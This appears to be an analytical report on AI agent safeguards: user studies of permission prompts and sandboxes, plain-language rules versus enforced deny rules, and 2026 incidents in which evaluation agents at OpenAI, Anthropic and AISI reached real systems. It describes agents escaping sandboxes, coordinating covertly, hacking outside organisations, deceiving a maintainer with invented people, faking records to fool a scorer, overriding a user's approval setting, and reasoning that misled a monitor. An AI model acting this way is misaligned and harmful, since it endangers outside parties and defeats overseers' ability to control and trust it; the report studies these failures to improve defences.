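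The model trained on flawed environments is a borderline case of misalignment. Its users wanted the task done, while it aimed for the score, and these goals differed whenever it could get the score by cheating. That arguably meets the strict definition of a misaligned model. But Anthropic describes a model that tried to succeed at whatever task it had, with no plan that extended beyond its tasks. An engineer who saw only its break-out might reasonably have called it overeager.

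An agent that takes a password from outside its sandbox may have believed that this was allowed if no rule forbade it. A clear prohibition in the prompt makes that explanation much less likely, and makes recklessness or a hidden goal more likely. The few violations that remain after a developer states the rules therefore deserve closer investigation than the earlier ones.

A rule prevents harm only if the agent is willing to follow it. A misaligned model may already know that its developers would object to the forbidden action, in which case the rule mostly helps it predict what they are likely to notice. The model might obey while the risk of discovery is high, making the rule look effective in a test, and break it later.

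The model trained on flawed environments gives some support to this worry. It tried to get around safety monitoring even though the monitoring was a fairly clear sign of what its developers did not want. A sentence in the prompt might not have stopped it either. Running Siren on that model, with and without the six rules, would test this more directly than running it on models that mostly follow instructions.

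The reporting tool has the same weakness, because a misaligned model could stay silent about a flaw it hoped to use later. O'Rahilly and Kaviani's version lets the model view security flaws in the sandbox as well as report them, which might help a misaligned model find one. Of the three measures, only auto mode can stop a model that refuses to cooperate, but its Siren score was measured on models that were not trying to fool it.

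The rules and reports can still help indirectly. A written limit gives a classifier a standard to enforce, as it did in Yang and colleagues' tests. A report from a well-behaved agent can lead engineers to repair the sandbox, which then also confines a model that would never have reported the flaw.

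## How users understand and use the safeguards

No published study appears to have asked users which threats they think a sandbox or an action classifier covers, so it is unknown how many count on these tools to stop a misaligned model. Researchers have instead measured things like how people answer permission requests and whether they relax when an agent runs in isolation. The results show that users often pay little attention and that many written safety rules work only if the model follows them.

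### How closely people check an agent's requests

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests, and its August figure was 97%. A high rate does not prove carelessness, since a careful user who received 97 harmless requests and three bad ones would also approve 97%. By comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people read plans more critically, although they may reject a plan only because they want a different design. The study of 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence of carelessness, because the testers refused fewer of the planted dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

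Many users have also reduced the number of permission requests they get. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow anything run through Python or Node, which in practice permits almost any command. Auto mode ignores such broad rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. About 62% of users had either tried the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

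Usage data doesn't show that users trust a safeguard too much, because it doesn't record why they chose a setting. Someone who turns off every check may be working in a well-isolated container or may accept the risk.

According to Anthropic, experienced users use automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The increase in interruptions may be small. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an earlier Anthropic study, describes experienced users as intervening only a little more than new users. It also says new users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions.

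Interrupting works only if the user notices a problem, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a misaligned model would try to keep its work looking normal.

Survey results are consistent with the usage data. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of the respondents, 21% said they often did so when the agent read secrets or other sensitive files, and 36% when it used the internet or connected tools. For at least one of the seven types, 64% said they often did so.

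Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. The figure was 61% among them and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs, which list what changed in each file, did look more closely at several risky types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that people have something concrete to check in a diff, whereas with a permission prompt they have to predict what an action will do.

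Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not use more safeguards.

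These are self-reports, and approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can be sensible. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by ignorance alone. Older research on security warnings found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Research on automation found that people monitor a machine less closely when they are busy with something else. Both conditions are common when an agent asks for permission while a developer is doing other work.

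### What developers think agents do out of sight

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain their understanding in their own words, described it as partial or absent.

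Users' understanding comes mostly from what they can see. One interviewee admitted they understood only the agent's output and "observable things". Another said it was impossible to tell what sub-agents, the helper agents that a main agent starts, were doing or what instructions they followed. Among respondents, 62.6% reported doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed.

Respondents find out what an agent has done by reviewing its changes by hand (73.9%) and reading its logs or reasoning (67.0%). But 42.1% of those who answered the questions about oversight sometimes skim or skip the reasoning because they are tired, short of time or overwhelmed by the amount of text. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a project, described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything.

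Developers in an earlier study relied even more on the agent's own account. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced users in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The users rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the results, they treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. Yet some knew that agents' explanations could be unreliable. One estimated that an agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time but always sounded confident.

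Relying on the plan is a reasonable shortcut with an honest agent, which will usually follow its plan closely. It offers little protection against a misaligned model, which can write an acceptable plan and then depart from it. If Anthropic's rejection rates reflect how closely people read, users read the plan most closely and the commands much less closely, even though a model can easily falsify the plan.

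In an experiment with 303 people, *Are You Sure?* (2026) found that only 2.7% recognised deception carried out through an agent, and that experts in the relevant field were more easily fooled. The study attributes these failures to wrong ideas about how agents work, not to carelessness. If that is right, warning people to read more carefully would not help much, because they would still look for the wrong signs.

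### Less attention inside a sandbox

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of those asked said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% said they were more likely to do so when the access had clear limits. Three of the 18 interviewees said they paid less attention to requests in such an environment because they relied on the sandbox.

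Prominent developers who write about their work with agents disagree about how much isolation matters. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found no consensus among them on sandbox design, though it quotes one who considers a sandbox the only credible solution.

Toolmakers encourage users to supervise contained agents less closely. Anthropic writes that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight", and it supplies a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended. Claude Code's built-in sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This could improve users' decisions, because they have fewer requests to review and those that remain are more likely to matter.

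Users can reasonably pay less attention to harms the sandbox prevents, but they may also pay less attention to harms it permits, such as damage to the project folder or a flaw in the code the agent hands over.

A made-up example shows how much the cause of a harmful action can matter. Suppose a user notices 30% of harmful actions without a sandbox and only 10% with one. If the sandbox stops 80% of accidental harms, the share that gets through falls from 70% to 18% (0.2 × 0.9), so the user is much safer despite noticing fewer harmful actions. Now suppose a misaligned model tends to take harmful actions that the sandbox allows, so the sandbox stops only 20% of the model's harmful actions. The share that gets through rises slightly, from 70% to 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

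No study has measured how much users' attention drops when an agent runs in a sandbox, so the size of the effect is unknown. Many sandbox users would have approved requests without reading them anyway, so the sandbox barely reduces their vigilance.

### When the agent asks to overstep

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people are better protected when they set rules in advance. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel, money and files. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

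The assistant took these extra steps with no attacker involved. Yan adapted the design from a prompt injection benchmark in which an outsider causes the unwanted actions, so the experiment instead tests how people respond to an overeager agent.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight of the actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that overstepped, to the user. Before the day began, the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

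The group that wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with about 60% in the group that decided case by case. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rule-writers also blocked less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

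The table shows how often participants approved each overreaching action when the system asked them.

| Action beyond the task | Every action needs approval | Model refers action to user | User's own "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
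| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column leaves out people who had already chosen "never" or "allow", so it partly reflects who was still being asked. This exclusion cannot explain the overall result, which also counts the automatic blocks. The experiment does not establish why people approved more under their own rules.

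In the middle column, the model referred every overreaching action to the user, and users still approved 46% of them. Even an action classifier with good judgement is therefore of limited use if it only asks a person who then agrees. Claude Code's auto mode blocks the action instead, but the agent may then ask the user to approve it, so a similar problem can return.

Approval rates for different actions ranged from 21% to 88% in the group that decided everything. A misaligned model could favour requests that people tend to approve, although the one approved most often here, the call to the airport, was also among the least harmful.

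Participants in all three groups reported high control, and the rule-writers felt no less in control than the others. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that people can feel protected without being better protected. It comes from a single simulated session of about 11 minutes, with no real money or data at stake. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the gap was similar in the original sample, at 25.0 points.

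### Asking a model and preventing an action

Developers often write their rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of plain-language instructions for Claude Code. The model reads an instruction such as "never publish this package" and decides how to act. Developers can also set deny rules in Claude Code. If a developer denies the publishing command, the software blocks it before it runs, whatever the model has decided.

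*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined how often Claude Code has a built-in control that could enforce the rules developers write. The study searched 481 public CLAUDE.md files for sentences containing words such as "must" and "never". A language model identified 870 of these sentences as security rules, and two security practitioners checked a sample. Only 4.4% of the rules had a control that covered the whole rule. Under looser standards for a match, the share was about 14% to 17%.

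Most rules, such as "Publish only when preparing a release", fail the strict test because they contain a condition or require judgement. A deny rule on publishing would block every release, and a rule that always prompts the user could not distinguish legitimate releases from others. "Never commit secrets" fails for a different reason, because the built-in permission rules can match a command or a file path but cannot check whether a file contains a secret.

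Developers cannot reliably tell from a rule's wording whether it has a matching control. Rules that began with "never" had one about as often as rules with "do not" or "always", though the margins of error were wide. A mistake in code usually causes an error or a failed test, but a developer who writes an unenforceable safety rule in the file gets no warning.

The share of rules that are actually enforced could be higher or lower than 4.4%, because some teams use their own scripts or automated checks, which the study did not count, and others may never have switched on the control that matches their rule. The files came mostly from new and little-known projects. Yan also did not ask developers whether they thought the sentences they wrote were binding, so the study shows that the file makes confusion easy, but it does not show that developers are confused.

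A written rule can help a great deal when the model follows it, as in the Siren tests. A deny rule does not depend on the model's compliance, but it blocks only the specified command, and a persistent agent may find another command with the same effect.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered a choice of "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking. When questioned, it responded that it had inferred permission from the user's request. Creating a draft is a minor action, but a user who chose that setting would expect a person to make the decision. Michael and Roesner warn that such designs appear to give users control while reducing the control they actually have.

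Refusals can also mislead users. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several of Codex's requests while fixing a bug. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee concluded that it had worked around the refusals. It may have found a legitimate alternative, as toolmakers intend, but the interviewee could not tell. The refusals applied to particular actions, though the interviewee may have meant to rule out the whole approach.

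### Whether users trust the safeguards too much

Users seem to distrust agents and to use safeguards for that reason. In Wu and colleagues' survey, between 62% and 68% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, insecure code, excessive permissions and leaks of secrets or personal data. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never grant administrator rights. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees worked in a sandbox because nobody can know for certain how an agent will behave.

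When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, 59% of the answers were requests for agents whose actions people could limit, observe or undo. One respondent wanted it to be hard for an agent to cause "a large, silent failure". Such a failure could come from a misaligned model as well as from an accident, though nothing suggests that the respondent was thinking of misalignment.

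People relax in isolated environments, approve risky actions without looking closely, and feel in control even when their rules have little effect. Their trust can also rest on weak evidence. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.0% of respondents were more willing to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation. A good record is better evidence about the risk of accidents than about whether a model is misaligned and waiting for an opportunity.

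None of these studies directly supports the further conclusion that users expect protection from a misaligned model. A developer who stops reading prompts inside a sandbox may be thinking only about accidental deletions, and may be right that the sandbox protects against those. Many users may never have considered a model with its own goals, and so have no belief about whether the sandbox would stop one. Others may know that it would not, but think such a model too unlikely to matter.

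Developers' reported concerns give some support to the idea that they rarely consider whether the model might be misaligned. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, whose main worries were subtle bugs that pass review, losing their own understanding of the code, security flaws and outdated context. As in the larger survey, users described harms without identifying their causes.

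Researchers who design permission systems mostly don't consider a misaligned model either. Of the 21 proposed systems Michael and Roesner reviewed, ten were designed for a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes or falls for planted instructions, and six had no stated threat model. All but one of the 21 assumed that both the agent and the company providing it were benign. If specialists usually make this assumption without discussing it, ordinary users probably do the same.

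These possibilities call for different responses. A user who wrongly believes that auto mode stops a scheming model needs to be told clearly that it may not. A user who already knows this but is too busy to read prompts would benefit more from a boundary that works without their attention.

A study could test whether users distinguish between accidents, prompt injection and misalignment by describing one harmful action, such as deleting a shared database, and varying only its cause. Participants would estimate how likely a sandbox, a permission prompt and a classifier were to stop the action when the agent was confused, following planted instructions or hiding a goal of its own. If their estimates were the same for all three causes, the researchers would still need to ask why, because a well-built hard boundary could be equally likely to stop the action in each case.

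## What the 2026 incidents showed about trust in containment

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that agents in their cybersecurity tests had attacked real organisations. All three had turned off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with hacking, to measure its full ability. They then relied mainly on the test environment and on whatever restraint the model had learned in training.

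Only OpenAI's agents escaped in the usual sense, by breaking through a boundary. Anthropic's models used an internet connection that was open by mistake, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and controlled network access separately. According to its technical report on the incident, these controls addressed uncontrolled outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and gaps in the records of each agent's network activity. Agents fetched software packages through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted. Artifactory could reach the internet to collect packages, but OpenAI did not intend the agents to use that connection for anything else.

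The company also assumed that agents working on separate tasks could not communicate. It had tested the sandbox beforehand, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret text. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks used Artifactory to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, with the help of login credentials they had found online.

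Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

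Most of these agents could already work out their flags by cheating. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, and the attack did not raise their scores.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated because the next step was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part.

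OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
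| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI took it offline, closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |

By 8 July, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw.

The July repairs closed the routes the agents had got through, which is a sensible response to a software fault and might have been enough if an agent had come across the fault by chance. But OpenAI went on giving persistent agents tasks they could not solve, so the agents had the same reason as before to look for a way out.

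OpenAI's description of the cause changed as it learned more. On 21 July, it called the Hugging Face breach "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By 26 August, it was describing "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", which it attributed to cheating for reward, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals.

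OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its interface offered no way to do so. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a reward. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. OpenAI was therefore relying on boundaries that its own training had partly taught agents to get around.

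The outside investigation supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did more than its account of why the safeguards failed. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated and agreed on the questions with the investigators, which excluded how well the safeguards worked and how the company responded. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, although it had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

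OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused again, stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Limited access had not led the company to stop in May. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs with no live internet access.

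### The connection Anthropic did not know about

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. All of Anthropic's incidents took place in exercises built by Irregular, an outside company, where Claude had to break into a fictional organisation and find a flag. The environment was meant to keep those attacks away from real systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left internet access open without either knowing. The prompts wrongly described the exercises as offline and set no limits on where Claude could search.

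Four models reached real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag in its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with nearly the same name. It did this in four separate runs, and in at least one it deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
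- An internal research model lost its target when the environment shut it down after 24 hours. It broke into unrelated systems nearby and stopped after it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to end the task, but another misconfiguration had disabled the command for doing so, and it went on to break into an outside system.

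On 30 July, when Anthropic knew of the first three cases, it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had false information about their environment and arguably acted reasonably on it. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to.

On 31 August, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It had needed several layers, including explicit limits in the prompt, a check that the sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a run. By then it also acknowledged that the models' own behaviour was part of the problem.

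On 9 September, Anthropic called that behaviour misaligned and conceded that it had been wrong to infer Claude's beliefs solely from what Claude said they were. The case in which the internal research model stopped had also become less encouraging. When staff re-ran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question.

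### Internet access by design at AISI

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. It used virtual machines to keep the agents away from its own systems. This worked, since no agent tried to break out. But AISI also gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would, which left no barrier between them and the public.

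According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

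AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough. It also had not instructed the agents not to deceive people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. AISI attributes the agents' misbehaviour mainly to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

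AISI has not determined how far the agents understood that their actions were real. It concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic's September assessment again named recklessness and biased reasoning, previously called motivated reasoning, as failings. They can look alike in a model's behavior, since a model that ignores a warning may have used faulty reasoning to dismiss it or may have acted without regard for the risk.

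Staff used resampling to tell the possible explanations apart. They changed one thing in the record of an incident and let the model continue from that point many times. If Mythos 5 published its package only because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, realistic evidence raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and in 22% of those runs the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

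Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge possible real-world effects as it went on. It did so in about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions shortly after it settled on publishing the package, but in only about 15% within some 200 actions. It acknowledged harm about twice as often when staff described the question as private (27% against 13%). When staff asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

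These results point to both biased reasoning and recklessness. The model's interpretation of the evidence drifted towards whatever let it continue, and its actions changed little even when its interpretation improved. Anthropic found weak signs in the model's internal activity that it sometimes doubted its own claims about a simulation. The company considers these signs inconclusive, and it found no evidence that the model knowingly lied in its reasoning.

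Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. It engaged the site in about two thirds of runs, with or without extra evidence that the business was genuine. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm message from the operator cut it to zero. A clear statement of the limits would probably have prevented this model's attack.

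The same remedy was less dependable for Mythos 5. The model stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity makes it keep going. The incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a rule given at the start of such a session may have much less effect by the time it matters. The Siren tests, where written rules worked well, are therefore a poor guide to how well the same rules would work over a very long task.

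When staff gave the internal research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

All of these experiments restart a model partway through a record that already contains bad behaviour, which may encourage more of it. Other models also graded most of the results. These limitations make the individual percentages less trustworthy than the comparisons between conditions.

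### Repeating the behaviour in simulation

Anthropic also built new scenarios in which a language model acted as an automated auditor and simulated the environment. In one, the agent faced a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Severe harm in this scenario meant faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting something malicious or breaking into an outside system. In another, the agent had an ordinary technical job that it could not finish without probing the limits of its sandbox.

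| Model | Runs with severe harm in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic presents Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as improvements. They are clearly better than Mythos 5, but in the hacking exercise both did severe harm more often than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Escape attempts declined more steadily. By Anthropic's own figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst performer throughout.

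The percentages do not estimate how often this would happen in real use, because the auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour. A more basic limitation is that a simulation can't establish whether the newer models would reason their way to believing that a real situation was fake. Every model that did severe harm had said, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the systems as real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

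A third scenario copied parts of the Hugging Face attack but removed the technical difficulty, to test whether models were willing to carry it out. None of the eight models did, but the model that Anthropic had deliberately trained on flawed environments carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

### Which safeguards would have caught the incidents

In July, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. In September, it reported the results when staff ran its safeguards on records of the first three incidents.

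| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Monitor that reads the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Missed it, flagging about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught it, flagging about half of the actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught it, probably only because the model had described the harm |

The filters against hacking would have stopped all three almost immediately, because the instructions openly described an attack. They also flagged more than 40% of turns when they were given only the model's actions. These filters don't depend on why an agent is hacking, which supports the argument that a block works whatever the cause, but they don't help against harm that doesn't look like hacking.

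Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 but would mostly have failed to stop the internal research model. This is probably because the internal model's record looked like a normal exercise, and auto mode was instructed to allow intended exercise activity. Auto mode prompts the user after three refusals in a row. If each verdict were independent, it would refuse any given three consecutive actions 29% of the time at Mythos 5's rate, but only 0.03% of the time at the internal model's. Even then, the safeguard would depend on the user saying no, and Anthropic's study found that people usually approve dangerous commands.

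The monitor in the last column reviews transcripts afterwards, mainly for sabotage. It missed Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody could be hurt. When staff removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50% of them. This is good evidence for auto mode's design, which hides the agent's explanations from the classifier. It also shows that a model can mislead a monitor unintentionally, through reasoning that is convincing but wrong.

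In March, Anthropic had called action classifiers and reasoning monitors complementary, and in these three cases each caught what the other missed. But the monitor probably depended on the internal model writing down what it had done, and a misaligned model would have reason to leave that out.

OpenAI ran similar checks. The version of its reasoning monitor deployed by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested. In live use, however, Auto-review checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and many of these agents' steps went through a package store they had permission to use, so it might have had fewer chances to flag actions than the replay suggests.

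None of these safeguards was running during the incidents. Both companies had protected their customers' sessions better than their own tests of more dangerous configurations, because they assumed the test environment would contain whatever happened inside it.

### What the cases imply about a misaligned model

There is a good case for treating Anthropic's incidents as operational failures, because a closed network would have stopped Mythos 5 whatever its reasons. The company still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

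However, the incidents required both a weakness in the containment and a model that would exploit it. When staff placed models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to proceed every time, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of runs. OpenAI's case also counts against a purely operational explanation, because OpenAI had tested its boundary and still lost control of agents that kept trying to get through it.

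None of these incidents was a case of a strictly misaligned model. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in its four cases, and AISI also traced the behaviour to the task. OpenAI's agents came closest, because they pursued a passing score instead of a real solution, and some risked their own scores to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the record of a command, although these were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

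The incidents show that a model can use some of the tactics people associate with misalignment without being misaligned. OpenAI's agents coordinated through a permitted service and kept finding new routes after staff closed old ones. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. An engineer who plans only for honest mistakes will be unprepared for agents that are merely trying too hard to finish a task.

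In these incidents, operators also trusted containment that they had not fully checked. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access but had not confirmed this. AISI relied on a judgement it had made about weaker models. OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding that its package store had been compromised, before its leaders understood that agents were using the store to communicate.

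Detection depended partly on the agents' conspicuous behavior. OpenAI's agents overloaded Artifactory, and AISI's alarm went off because an agent used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Anthropic's models made no effort to hide, yet the company took about seven months to find the January break-in. A model trying to avoid attention would have been harder to find.

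## How AI companies count these safeguards in their own risk assessments

In risk assessments of its own models, Anthropic gives sandboxes and auto mode a little credit as protection against misalignment. When it did so in April 2026, it said it had not tested either tool for that purpose. OpenAI relies on similar tools for its own agents but has published stronger evidence for its sandboxes than for its action classifier.

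### Anthropic's claim in April

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used heavily in-house and released only to selected customers. It estimates the risk that the model would act on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by tampering with safety research. The assessment counts any action that clearly breaks Anthropic's written principles for Claude, including reckless workarounds whose harm is a side effect. It excludes honest mistakes, which are among the main things Anthropic tuned auto mode to stop.

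Anthropic divides the risk into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite the safeguards. Sandboxes and classifiers mostly affect the second. For its most autonomous internal agents, the company uses "either some form of sandboxing or blocking auto-mode classifiers". But it had not evaluated either against the kinds of harm in the assessment, and it thought Mythos Preview could probably bypass at least one of them, because the model had already bypassed earlier versions for harmless purposes.

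Anthropic still believes that the tools slightly reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. It also expects them to make an attempt harder to hide from the monitors that review transcripts afterwards, and to make a model without coherent malign goals less likely to try at all. The last benefit does not apply to a model that is misaligned in the strict sense. Anthropic gives no measurements of these effects.

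The word "either" also covers an agent that has only the classifier, and such an agent lacks a hard boundary. A month later, however, Anthropic described auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

Anthropic considers six ways the model could cause harm and rates each safeguard as a weak or moderate reason for reassurance.

| What the model might do | Safeguards and other limits on harm, with Anthropic's rating | Sandboxing or classifiers included? |
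|---|---|---|
| Do safety research badly on purpose | Staff's limited trust in its work (moderate); monitoring (weak) | No |
| Sabotage selected safety research | Monitoring (moderate); staff's limited trust (weak) | No |
| Hide flaws in code for later models to exploit | Monitoring (moderate); other security, such as network limits (moderate) | No |
| Corrupt the training data of later models | Data review and monitoring (weak); better safeguards in future (weak) | No |
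| Copy a model's weights, the numbers that define it, to an outside server | Limited harm even if it succeeds (moderate); monitoring (weak); weight security, blocking tools and monitoring combined (weak) | Yes, in the combined group |
| Run an unmonitored copy of itself inside Anthropic | Monitoring (weak); staff noticing unusual computer use (weak) | No |

In one row, Anthropic groups sandboxing and classifiers with limits on how fast data can leave and a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights. It rates the group as weak, so readers cannot tell from the rating how much the classifiers contribute.

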